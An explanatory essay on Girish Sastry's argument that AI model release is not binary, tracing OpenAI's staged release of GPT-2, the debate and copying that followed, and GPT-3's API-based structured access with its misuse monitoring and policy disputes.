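# Girish Sastry's "Beyond 'Release' vs. 'Not Release'" and what OpenAI learned from releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3

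## What did Sastry argue, and what was the essay answering?

"Beyond 'Release' vs. 'Not Release'" is a short commentary by Girish Sastry of OpenAI on how developers make AI models available to other people. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published it on October 18, 2021. Sastry argued that a developer may have a great many options between publishing a model in full and keeping it private. OpenAI had already tried two of them. It had published the language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and since 2020 it had let outsiders use the larger GPT-3 through an online service without giving them a copy.

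### Weights, APIs and the habit of open publication

The term "foundation model" was two months old when the commentary appeared. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) define it as a model, such as GPT-3, that learns from broad data and can then be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They warn that because many products may rest on the same few models, a flaw in one model can reach everyone who uses something built on it. This also makes the decision about who may examine the model more important.

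Training such a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has the file containing the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model or retrain it to behave differently.

An application programming interface, or API, lets people use a model without having its weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send in text over the internet and get text back. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes a model as both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can put to work. Publishing the weights gives people both, while an API gives them only the use of the tool. Shevlane calls this kind of controlled use structured access.

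Publishing had been the default for most AI researchers. In a doctoral thesis on the subject, Shevlane calls the open sharing of code and models "routine and expected" in the field. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, attribute the habit to two aims, spreading the benefits of research across society and letting scientists criticize and build on one another's work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, appealed to the aim of building on others' work when it criticized OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. It argued that trained language models help academics with other language tasks, and that most developers in the field shared their models for this reason, as Google had recently done with BERT.

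OpenAI broke with that habit in February 2019, when it published only the smallest version of GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it said it feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts.

### The Stanford report on release and auditing

CRFM introduced itself and the term "foundation model" in a report in August 2021. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, say the report was 212 pages long and written by 32 faculty members and 117 researchers and students. It drew a strong response, and CRFM collected some of the replies on a page titled *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"*. Bommasani and Liang thank seven people, including Sastry, for extended commentaries.

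The other contributors mostly argued about what the models were. Marcus and Davis objected that this was a new name for an existing general approach. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, liked the idea of training big generic models and then adapting them, but stressed the importance of perception and action in the physical world. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, thought the Stanford researchers had identified the right themes but had not followed them to their conclusions. Sastry's subject was narrower and more practical, and the Stanford researchers had already discussed it in section 5.6.4 of the report, "Release and Auditing."

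They begin with GPT-2 and weigh the possible harms of release, chiefly misuse, against the benefit of outside scrutiny, which they think a developer cannot reproduce internally. Outside auditors are more numerous and more varied than any company's staff, and they can test a model, and the products built on it, in many more settings. Others can then use their findings to judge how far to trust the model.

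Release also lets people adapt a model to needs that its developer ignores. Some language models can apply what they learn in one language to another, so an open copy may serve speakers of languages with too little text to train a model of their own. The Stanford researchers admit that many people who could download a large model lack the computing power to load it, let alone change it. But engineers were finding ways to run large models on simpler equipment and to train small models to imitate large ones.

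The Stanford researchers sort potential wrongdoers by what they could do without any release. A government or other well-equipped institution that can run a large disinformation campaign, wage cyberwarfare or carry out targeted phishing can probably also build its own model. Withholding a model would do little to stop it, so the researchers give these harms little weight in the decision, though they are potentially the gravest. That leaves harm by people who could use a finished model but could never make one, such as spam and abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests. The researchers judge that the benefits of release outweigh harms of this size, because the few teams able to build foundation models cannot imagine every good use or every revealing test.

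The argument is persuasive for the models of 2021 but weaker as a general rule. An institution that could train its own model still saves money and time if someone publishes one. The argument also gives little weight to less capable wrongdoers, and whether that is right depends on how much a model can help them. If a later model could help an amateur do something far worse than write fake reviews, the same reasoning might lead to the opposite conclusion.

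The Stanford researchers didn't want every model published either. They expected companies to keep some models proprietary, and they thought nobody should release models trained on private data such as medical records. They recommended auditing proprietary models during a staged release, while access is still widening. Auditors would need more access than ordinary customers get, so the researchers suggested giving them access to the training data and to an API that includes gradients (figures showing how small changes to an input or a weight would alter the output).

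They also wanted someone other than the developer to choose who gets early access. A developer that picks its own examiners is open to accusations of favoritism and of managing public opinion about its product. Examiners may also suspect they will lose access if they share unflattering results. A neutral "staged release board," or auditors from the federal government, could remove both problems and make sure that the first users come from a range of disciplines and parts of society.

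These proposals are in some tension with the section's main question, which is whether the benefit of release outweighs the harm from people able to use "a released model or API." That wording treats a downloadable file and a supervised online service alike, but an audit through an API, during a staged release overseen by a board, falls between full publication and secrecy.

### Sastry's claim

The full text of Sastry's commentary was inaccessible, so the only evidence of its argument here is its title and one quoted sentence. In their 2022 article *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues credit Sastry with the point that release is not binary and quote the sentence "there may be a vast and underexplored design space of release options."

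In engineering, a "design space" is all the designs that one could produce by combining the available choices. Applied to release, the phrase implies that a developer makes several choices at once. The word "underexplored" describes what developers were doing in practice, and it fits what Liang and colleagues found seven months later. Meta and the research collective EleutherAI favored broadly open release. OpenAI offered the public an API, Microsoft offered one to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. These developers were using only a few of the possible combinations, and each had chosen its own without any shared norm.

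The sentence is cautious ("may be") and doesn't rank the options. Researchers who want all model weights to be public could accept it, as could those who want none to be. It shifts the argument from whether to release a model to which arrangement would do the most good for the least harm, which only experience with particular arrangements can answer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Sastry, among others, for the similarly modest observation that the release landscape is complex.

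### An earlier list of options

Ovadya and Whittlestone had made the same point two years before Sastry about synthetic media (realistic audio, video, images and text that a computer generates or alters). They rejected the choice between "release" and "don't release" because it makes people who value openness and people who fear misuse each see only the option they dislike, which polarizes the debate. They set out alternatives along three dimensions instead.

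| Dimension | Options that Ovadya and Whittlestone list |
|---|---|
| Content | A system people can run; a system people can modify; source code; training data; trained models; a paper or concept; ideas about harmful uses |
| Timing | At once; after a fixed delay; after periodic reviews of the risk; after an outside event, such as another group replicating the work; in stages of increasing power |
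| Distribution | The public; applicants whom the developer approves case by case; people and organizations with a recognized safety level; trusted research communities |

Choosing one option from each row gives 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 combinations. Some make little sense, but the count leaves out packages of several items and differences of degree within each option, such as how much detail a paper contains, so "vast" was a fair word.

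Some of the options were already in use. The researchers behind Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in video, did not release their code. The video company Synthesia worked only with clients it had vetted closely. Lyrebird, which cloned voices, required users to speak particular phrases, so that an existing recording of someone else would not be enough.

Ovadya and Whittlestone endorsed no single approach, and they described several ways restrictions can fail. A rival laboratory may publish what the first one held back. Two harmless pieces of research may become dangerous in combination, and a field may advance in steps so small that no one can identify the dangerous one. They argued that slowing the spread of a technique can still help if others use the time to prepare defenses. They also acknowledged that restriction can concentrate power in a few research groups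 and alarm the public needlessly. Having more release options eases some of these disagreements, though it doesn't settle whether restrictions work. An outside body that managed access, for instance, might limit misuse without leaving all the power with the developer.

The idea was therefore not new in October 2021, but by then developers had more experience to draw on, including experience with GPT-3's API, which did not exist when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote.

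### Where the two-way choice misleads

Suppose a company has a model that writes fluent letters. Most people want it for their correspondence, but a few want it for spam. If the company publishes the weights, both groups have the model permanently. If it keeps the model private, nobody outside the company can use it, including researchers who want to test it. But the company can also run the model on its own machines, require users to log in, watch for bulk mailings and close spammers' accounts without affecting other users. If the rules turn out to be too strict or too loose, it can change them the following month. People can then use the model, but nobody outside the company has a copy, so neither "released" nor "not released" describes it well. Someone who asks only whether to release the model is likely to overlook this option.

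Intermediate options can also fail. Shevlane describes DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could generate nothing without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Shevlane concludes that someone given partial information about a model knows either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything, so withholding information can't limit people to the good uses. If that is right, the first row of the table offers less control than its length suggests, and a developer that wants to allow some uses and prevent others has to supervise how the model is used.

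Kapoor and colleagues give the best reason for keeping a two-way division in some discussions. They list the usual complications (which items, for whom, for what purposes, and how access changes over time) but still divide models into open and closed by whether the weights are widely available, a division they call "reductive, but useful." The division is useful because a developer can restrict or cut off access to a closed model. Once it has released the weights, it can stop distributing them, but it cannot recall the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. Ovadya and Whittlestone made a similar point when they compared growing access to a technology to a ratchet, which turns only one way. The order of decisions therefore matters. A company that starts with an API can still publish the weights later, but once it has published them, it can no longer limit access to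 the API.

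## How did the staged release of GPT-2 work, and what did it teach?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the weights of four versions, from smallest to largest, between then and November. The larger versions have more parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and write more coherent text.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
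| February | 124 million | A blog post, a technical paper and some of the code |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on GPT-2's social effects and a template agreement for sharing models with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

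OpenAI did not announce these stages at the start. In February it said only that it was withholding the trained model as an experiment and would discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it explained that it would release the versions gradually, so that people could study each one and judge its effects before the next. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reconstructs OpenAI's decision from blog posts, Twitter and 42 interviews with members of the AI research community from 2019 to 2021. The interviewees include OpenAI employees and people who built copies of GPT-2, so the study is good evidence of their reasoning, though not of how many other researchers agreed with them.

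In August OpenAI said it expected to publish the largest version "in a few months," but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It didn't specify which findings, or how much misuse, would be enough to change it.

Of the four partners, Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* includes the terms of the sharing agreement. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially, and they had to update OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher,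 and OpenAI could block it only on safety grounds.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how well GPT-2 could write fake news. In their early surveys, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article, and a person picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75 percent, which was statistically similar to the real article's.

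A propagandist might not have time to pick the best attempts, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. They took 300 stories from each of the three larger versions, all generated from the first sentence of an article about a North Korean cargo ship. Software removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away, and nobody reported suspecting that a machine had written the story.

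These results supported the November release, since the largest version was barely more convincing than the one already public. They were less reassuring about the August release of the 774-million version, which brought the bigger jump. OpenAI had already published that version by the time Kreps and McCain reported the second study in October. The early surveys were available in August, however, and OpenAI wrote in the post releasing the model that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models."

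OpenAI tested detectors on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts, so guessing would score 50 percent. A simple detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs scored 88 percent on the smallest version's text and 74 percent on the largest's. Those scores rose to 97 and 93 percent, respectively, when GPT-2 picked each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, which makes the text less varied. A stronger detector that OpenAI built from another language model, RoBERTa, scored about 95 percent on the largest version's text.

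Accuracy of 95 percent is too low for a website to rely on. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector misjudges 5 percent of both human and machine posts. Among a million posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones, but it would also flag 49,500 that people wrote. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy. It advised websites to look at other signs as well, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an IP address.

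The detection tests also showed a weakness in staged release. Detectors trained on text from a larger version of GPT-2 worked well on text from smaller versions, but those trained on a smaller version's text did worse on text from larger ones. Staged release depends on people being able to prepare for a larger model by studying a smaller one, and for detection this only partly worked.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, training each further on a different set of texts: white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, or Marxist-Leninist works. They generated about 50 texts from each model, starting from a phrase about the greatest danger facing the world, and compared the texts' vocabulary and topics. The texts fell into clear ideological groups, with some lapses. For example, the white-supremacist model produced a text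 that attacked Christianity for several lines before attacking Islam. The researchers measured how closely the texts resembled their sources, but not whether the texts would persuade or recruit anyone.

Fine-tuning also made the texts much harder to detect. The researchers ran a small sample through a detector built for Grover, a fake-news model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and it missed most of the fine-tuned texts. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so the researchers concluded that if it flagged even one or two percent of a network's posts, experts would have reason to suspect that the network was using a language model.

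To study bias, OpenAI's staff gave the two largest versions of GPT-2 an opening phrase and sorted at least 100 continuations. GPT-2 usually described a "criminal" as male and linked "God" with Christianity. It more often described female victims as suffering sexual or domestic violence and male victims as being shot or beaten. The only statistically significant difference between the two versions was that the largest was more likely to continue a Bangla sentence in Bangla or a related language, though often in gibberish. Withholding the largest version therefore did not prevent these biases, because the 774-million-parameter version already had them. OpenAI responded by documenting the biases for users.

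OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and organized hate. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, which OpenAI attributed to press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. They seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI saw talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. This is fair evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and professional criminals, who don't usually plan in public. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

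By November OpenAI had seen little sign of harm and many helpful uses, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar, and it published the largest version. It thought that staged release, combined with partnerships, would be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI." But it had found partnerships laborious, because each required its own negotiation. It suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, but warned that every extra partner increased the chance of a leak. It had also struggled to learn whether other groups were about to publish similar models, any of which could make its own delay pointless.

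### The argument over withholding

Outsiders were debating the decision within a day of the announcement. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that copying the largest version would take a month on 80 graphics processors and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He concluded that the world had at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But the cost would shut out small organizations without stopping a foreign government that wanted to influence an election. Howard thought the best defense against such a campaign was for many people to have the same tools. Despite this argument for release, he ended undecided.

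The EFF wanted academic researchers to have the full model and objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. OpenAI had called its approach "responsible disclosure," a term from computer security for keeping a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. The EFF replied that no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for full publication. It also complained that a few journalists had tried the full model while independent researchers had only a list of general risks. It doubted that any organization could judge its own work objectively and asked OpenAI to consult a wider range of experts before making such decisions.

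OpenAI's later steps addressed some of these objections. From May the public knew that larger versions might follow, and the partnerships gave some researchers early access. But OpenAI still chose the partners and made the final decision.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Fake comments in the American debate over net neutrality had been easy to recognize because they were nearly identical, but GPT-2 could vary the wording. Zelikman expected someone to put a copy online within months, but he thought withholding the model would still give lawmakers some time to respond and let researchers practice making release decisions while the stakes were fairly low. Like the EFF, he wanted some outside researchers to have the full model, though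 only under contract and for specific projects.

### How quickly others copied GPT-2

The Grover team started work in April 2019 and described its model in late May. Like OpenAI, it withheld the largest version from the public, but it published the code for training it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, also gave the largest version to researchers who emailed him, after doing little more than googling their names. He told Shevlane that keeping such models from researchers was the greater danger, because it would leave them with no defense when an adversary built a better one.

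In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, told him more about the possible misuses, but Leahy still leaned toward publishing. Then he heard from Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make highly advanced AI safe. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he wanted researchers to get used to caution before someone built a more dangerous model. This persuaded Leahy to keep his copy private, though it turned out to be much weaker than the original.

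Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, did publish theirs, on August 22. On most tests it scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on ten training runs, the first of which turned out best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the same for under $10,000. In September a team at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that gave users more control over the kind of text it wrote.

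Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success." By the study's estimate, about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. That is longer than Howard's minimum of a couple of months but shorter than the nearly nine months that OpenAI withheld the model. OpenAI waited another two and a half months after the Brown students published their copy, and that part of the delay could have stopped few people.

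Part of the difficulty was commercial. Google wanted researchers to train large models on its chips, and according to Gokaslan, projects like his were good advertising for them. The chipmaker Nvidia published code for training a model with 8.3 billion parameters, which made copying easier for anyone with enough of its processors. But it kept the model's weights private, and a senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane Nvidia did so to avoid bad publicity. The AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 also held back their larger models until OpenAI released its own, although AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

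Shevlane attributes the failures of coordination to the structure of the field. Researchers work in hundreds of organizations, universities have little power to stop them from publishing, and careers depend on papers. Most of the knowledge needed to copy a new model is already public. In August 2019 OpenAI described coordination as "difficult, but possible." OpenAI managed it with companies that had reputations to protect, and with Leahy after two long conversations, but the Brown students alone were enough to end the delay.

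### The later dispute over the lesson

Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models, later than OpenAI expected and so far with less serious effects. The most disruptive use, mass-producing poor-quality text to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark thought OpenAI had made a mistake by imagining how a group as skilled as itself would misuse GPT-2. Few such groups existed, and misuse spread only once simple interfaces let ordinary people use the technology. Because OpenAI had tested fake news but not, for instance, impersonation, its warnings were harder to trust.

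Clark suspected that withholding the model had also backfired by provoking people to copy GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy supported this in an interview with Shevlane, saying that OpenAI had made GPT-2 mysterious and frightening, which made copying it "much cooler." Publishing the largest version in February would have removed the need for copies, but it would also have let anyone planning to misuse the model start at once.

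Clark also argued that nobody can control a technology whose price drops as quickly as GPT-2's did. He estimated that, even on cautious assumptions, the cost of training it fell from $100,000 in 2019 to $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a comparable model at only about $20. This is a strong argument against trying to withhold a model forever, but from May 2019 onward OpenAI was only trying to delay release. Clark had become wary of strict rules, such as licenses for AI developers, that are based on confident predictions. He still supported one of OpenAI's recommendations from 2019, that governments monitor what AI can do and how it affects society.

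In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* linked the company's caution over GPT-2 to its earlier belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match people at all mental tasks, would arrive in a sudden leap. If so, OpenAI wrote, the way to learn about safety was to handle existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." It now expected gradual progress and favored "iterative deployment," which means releasing systems and improving their safety by learning from how people use them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes a blunter wording of the passage, in which the caution is "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release the model." The version on OpenAI's site has "initially didn't release."

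Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the release, accused the company of rewriting history. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment." Brundage argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He feared that OpenAI was now demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down, and would "otherwise, just keep shipping." OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

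Statements by OpenAI's staff nearer the time mostly support Brundage's account. The company is right that the decision was partly practice for later models. A senior employee told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic, and that unless publication norms began to change at once, "we're not going to be ready to change them in five years." But that employee expected rapid, continuing progress, which is a reason to practice whether or not AGI arrives in a leap. Colleagues also worried about GPT-2 itself, and some urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Brundage's description is a little generous in one respect, because OpenAI did not present the release as a series of steps until May 2019.

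Clark thinks OpenAI claimed more in 2019 than its experiments could support. His former colleague Brundage draws nearly the opposite warning from the episode, and thinks a company that waits for conclusive evidence will act too late. GPT-2 is a poor test of Brundage's warning because it was not very dangerous. If OpenAI was too cautious, the harm was that most researchers had to wait up to nine months for the largest version. If a company released a much more dangerous model too early, it could not correct the mistake by waiting.

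## What changed when GPT-3 was offered only through an API?

OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API, which allowed it to restrict access later if something went wrong. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a May 2020 paper that Sastry co-authored, and on June 11 it invited outsiders to apply for API access. It did not publish the weights. According to *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022), Microsoft was the only other company with access to the model itself.

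### How the API worked

A customer's program sent OpenAI some text, called a prompt, and GPT-3 continued it by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or part of a word) was likely to come next. Customers could also see the five most likely candidates for each token. In May 2022, Giansiracusa wrote that about a thousand words cost between 0.1 and 7 cents, depending on the version of GPT-3.

Every GPT-3 request went through OpenAI's own machines, which gave the company controls it lacked over GPT-2 once that model's weights were public. It could turn down applicants. It capped how much each customer could generate, partly because someone with enough of GPT-3's output could use it to train an imitation. OpenAI staff told Shevlane that they also built software to look for particular kinds of misuse, including a classifier that recognized political text. OpenAI could close the accounts of customers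 who broke the rules, and it could change the model for everyone if the model behaved badly.

Developers who wanted to build GPT-3 into a product had to pass a review before launch. OpenAI (2020) asked how risky the product was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It was most wary of open-ended products, which let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass. Shevlane explains how a developer could make one by inserting each question into a template of sample exchanges. In one exchange, the chatbot declines to name a presidential candidate because it only discusses mathematics. The hope was that GPT-3 would continue the pattern. OpenAI could check that the developer kept using the template.

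OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that, without an API, few organizations except large companies could have benefited from them. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily, because it could still change who had access and what they could use it for.

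Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, was now trying to build an open GPT-3 with the research collective EleutherAI. He told Shevlane that people complained they couldn't use even a version with 2.7 billion parameters, and that running the full-sized model would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. He agreed that an API was in some ways the more open option.

Access widened over the next 17 months. The private beta began with companies and researchers, including Reddit and the Middlebury Institute. By September 2020, a separate program for academics had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places. By March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, and it was producing about 4.5 billion words a day.

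On November 18, 2021, a month after Sastry's commentary appeared, OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist. It credited better safeguards, including a free content filter and versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions more closely. Anyone in a supported country could now sign up, though developers still needed approval to launch a product. OpenAI continued to ban hate speech and spam, and banned adult content because its software could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable material. In March 2022 Shevlane counted 152 supported countries, which did not include China or Russia.

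### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it saw

OpenAI had searched internet forums for misuse of GPT-2. With GPT-3, it could examine what its own customers were doing through the API. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what it found over almost two years.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and for malware written with Codex, a related model that produces computer code. It detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

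AI Dungeon, a game that used GPT-3 to continue stories that players began, also surprised OpenAI. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop." An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had anticipated problems with political content but hadn't foreseen this.

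OpenAI also changed its mind about limiting how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. It had set the limit because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. But a pilot study of longer texts showed that such limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. The API let OpenAI test the limit, which it could hardly have done by searching forums.

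OpenAI adapted its detection systems to the misuse it was seeing. Academic tests of language models often missed such misuse, so OpenAI built its own classifiers for material such as hate speech and self-harm, and used them to filter the training data for later models. It admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training data too lightly because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. It had also been slow to act when its policies did not clearly cover a case.

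These lessons come only from misuse that OpenAI could recognize. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, persuaded a PhD student with access to run prompts for him. For two weeks he posted roughly one GPT-3 self-help article a day, pretending a person had written it, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not stop him. Porr pointed out to Shevlane that the text looked innocent and the deception lay in where he posted it. The same is true of much propaganda, so OpenAI could easily have missed influence operations.

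Outsiders can't check the pattern either. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* advises other developers to publish what they learn about misuse, but OpenAI did not break down its hundreds of cases by type in its 2022 account. It said only that it was looking for ways to share such statistics.

Two years later, OpenAI (2024) gave a more serious example when the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked for views on open-weight models. OpenAI and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using two later models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI knowing. An advantage of an API is that OpenAI can detect such users and cut them off, though they may be able to open another account or switch to a different model.

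OpenAI did not conclude that every model should stay behind an API. It told the NTIA that open weights help academics study a model's internals and let people run models on their own devices. It also expected the leading models' abilities to spread widely eventually. Before then, a developer could help strengthen society's defenses, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to improve their cybersecurity.

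### Structured access

GPT-3 was Shevlane's main early example of structured access, which combines two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use a model and for what. To prevent a model from being used for medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around those limits by retraining the model or making their own copy. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI could not control what people did with the versions it published, and the smaller versions were worse at useful tasks as well as harmful ones.

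Shevlane, who studied the GPT-3 platform, found that OpenAI could now judge individual uses instead of the whole model. OpenAI's rules covered uses it had not raised as problems with GPT-2, such as extracting personal information from data or sorting tweets by their politics. Shevlane suspects that developers pay most attention to the risks they have some way to control. If so, a company that publishes a model's weights may overlook risks it would notice if it ran an API.

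The API also made each decision easier to reverse. OpenAI could offer the largest version of GPT-3 at the start and adjust the rules as it learned more, instead of working up from smaller versions as it had with GPT-2.

This flexibility had limits in practice. Banning a use that customers had built a business on would hurt those customers, which gave OpenAI a reason to hesitate. Rules were also hard to write. One employee didn't mind a user showing GPT-3 to friends but didn't want anyone asking it about Muhammad on stage, and found it very difficult to put the difference into legal language. The API also gave OpenAI no control over the ideas in its paper, which other companies could use to build their own models.

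### Objections to offering only an API

One objection is that OpenAI was protecting a product. It listed revenue first among its reasons for choosing an API, and an employee told Shevlane in an interview that the API began around January 2020 as an internal research tool that staff soon realized they could sell. Shevlane suspects that OpenAI would have kept the weights private for a long time even without a product. A company needs control over access both to charge for a model and to prevent its misuse, so the two aims often support each other. They conflict when a harmful use is profitable. OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which may benefit the people who buy it while making public information worse. An API does not ensure that the company will put the public first in such a case.

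Giansiracusa, a mathematician, objected that GPT-3 was "application open but research closed." Researchers could not see its weights or its activations, the numbers that show how strongly each part of the model responds to an input. They also could not alter individual parts of the model, study versions from earlier in training or search the training data. One researcher told Shevlane that without that data, nobody could be sure GPT-3 had solved a new problem instead of repeating an answer from the internet. Quotas also limited the number of experiments.

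Even so, researchers used the API to study GPT-3's mathematical ability, its truthfulness and its bias against Muslims. From December 2021 they could also fine-tune it on OpenAI's servers, so Giansiracusa was wrong to write the following May that outsiders could not. A developer could allow more without handing over the weights. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the company a program to analyze the model, and the company could run it and return the results. This would answer much of the objection, but OpenAI would have to do the extra work, and researchers would have to trust the results.

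The harder problem is that one company decided who could use GPT-3 and for what. Liang and colleagues at Stanford CRFM describe a tension between the open production of scientific knowledge and the risk of unsafe uses, and with an API the developer alone decides how to resolve it. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights wouldn't give the public that power, because each person could use the model but would have no say in how others used it. The weak wouldn't necessarily benefit most, either. If handcuffs became widely available, the police would still make the arrests, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

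Shevlane argues that governments could regulate an API more easily than published weights, because they could order one company to forbid a use instead of pursuing thousands of people with copies. That is a good argument for APIs under public oversight, which GPT-3's API did not have. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that small companies shouldn't make these decisions, but that OpenAI had to because there were no adequate rules.

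### How long others took to catch up

Anyone who could get a similar model elsewhere could ignore OpenAI's rules. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examined how soon that became possible, using case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 and share the weights. It came out in May 2022, by Cottier's count 23 months after GPT-3's publication, whereas copies of GPT-2 had taken four to seven months. Meta gave OPT-175B only to researchers it approved, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, but by July anyone could download BLOOM, a model of similar size from an international research project.

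Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, though the true figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Meta probably spent only about $6 million, partly because it had more efficient chips. EleutherAI had no such budget. Google couldn't lend it enough computing power, and a global shortage delayed the chips that another company offered. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

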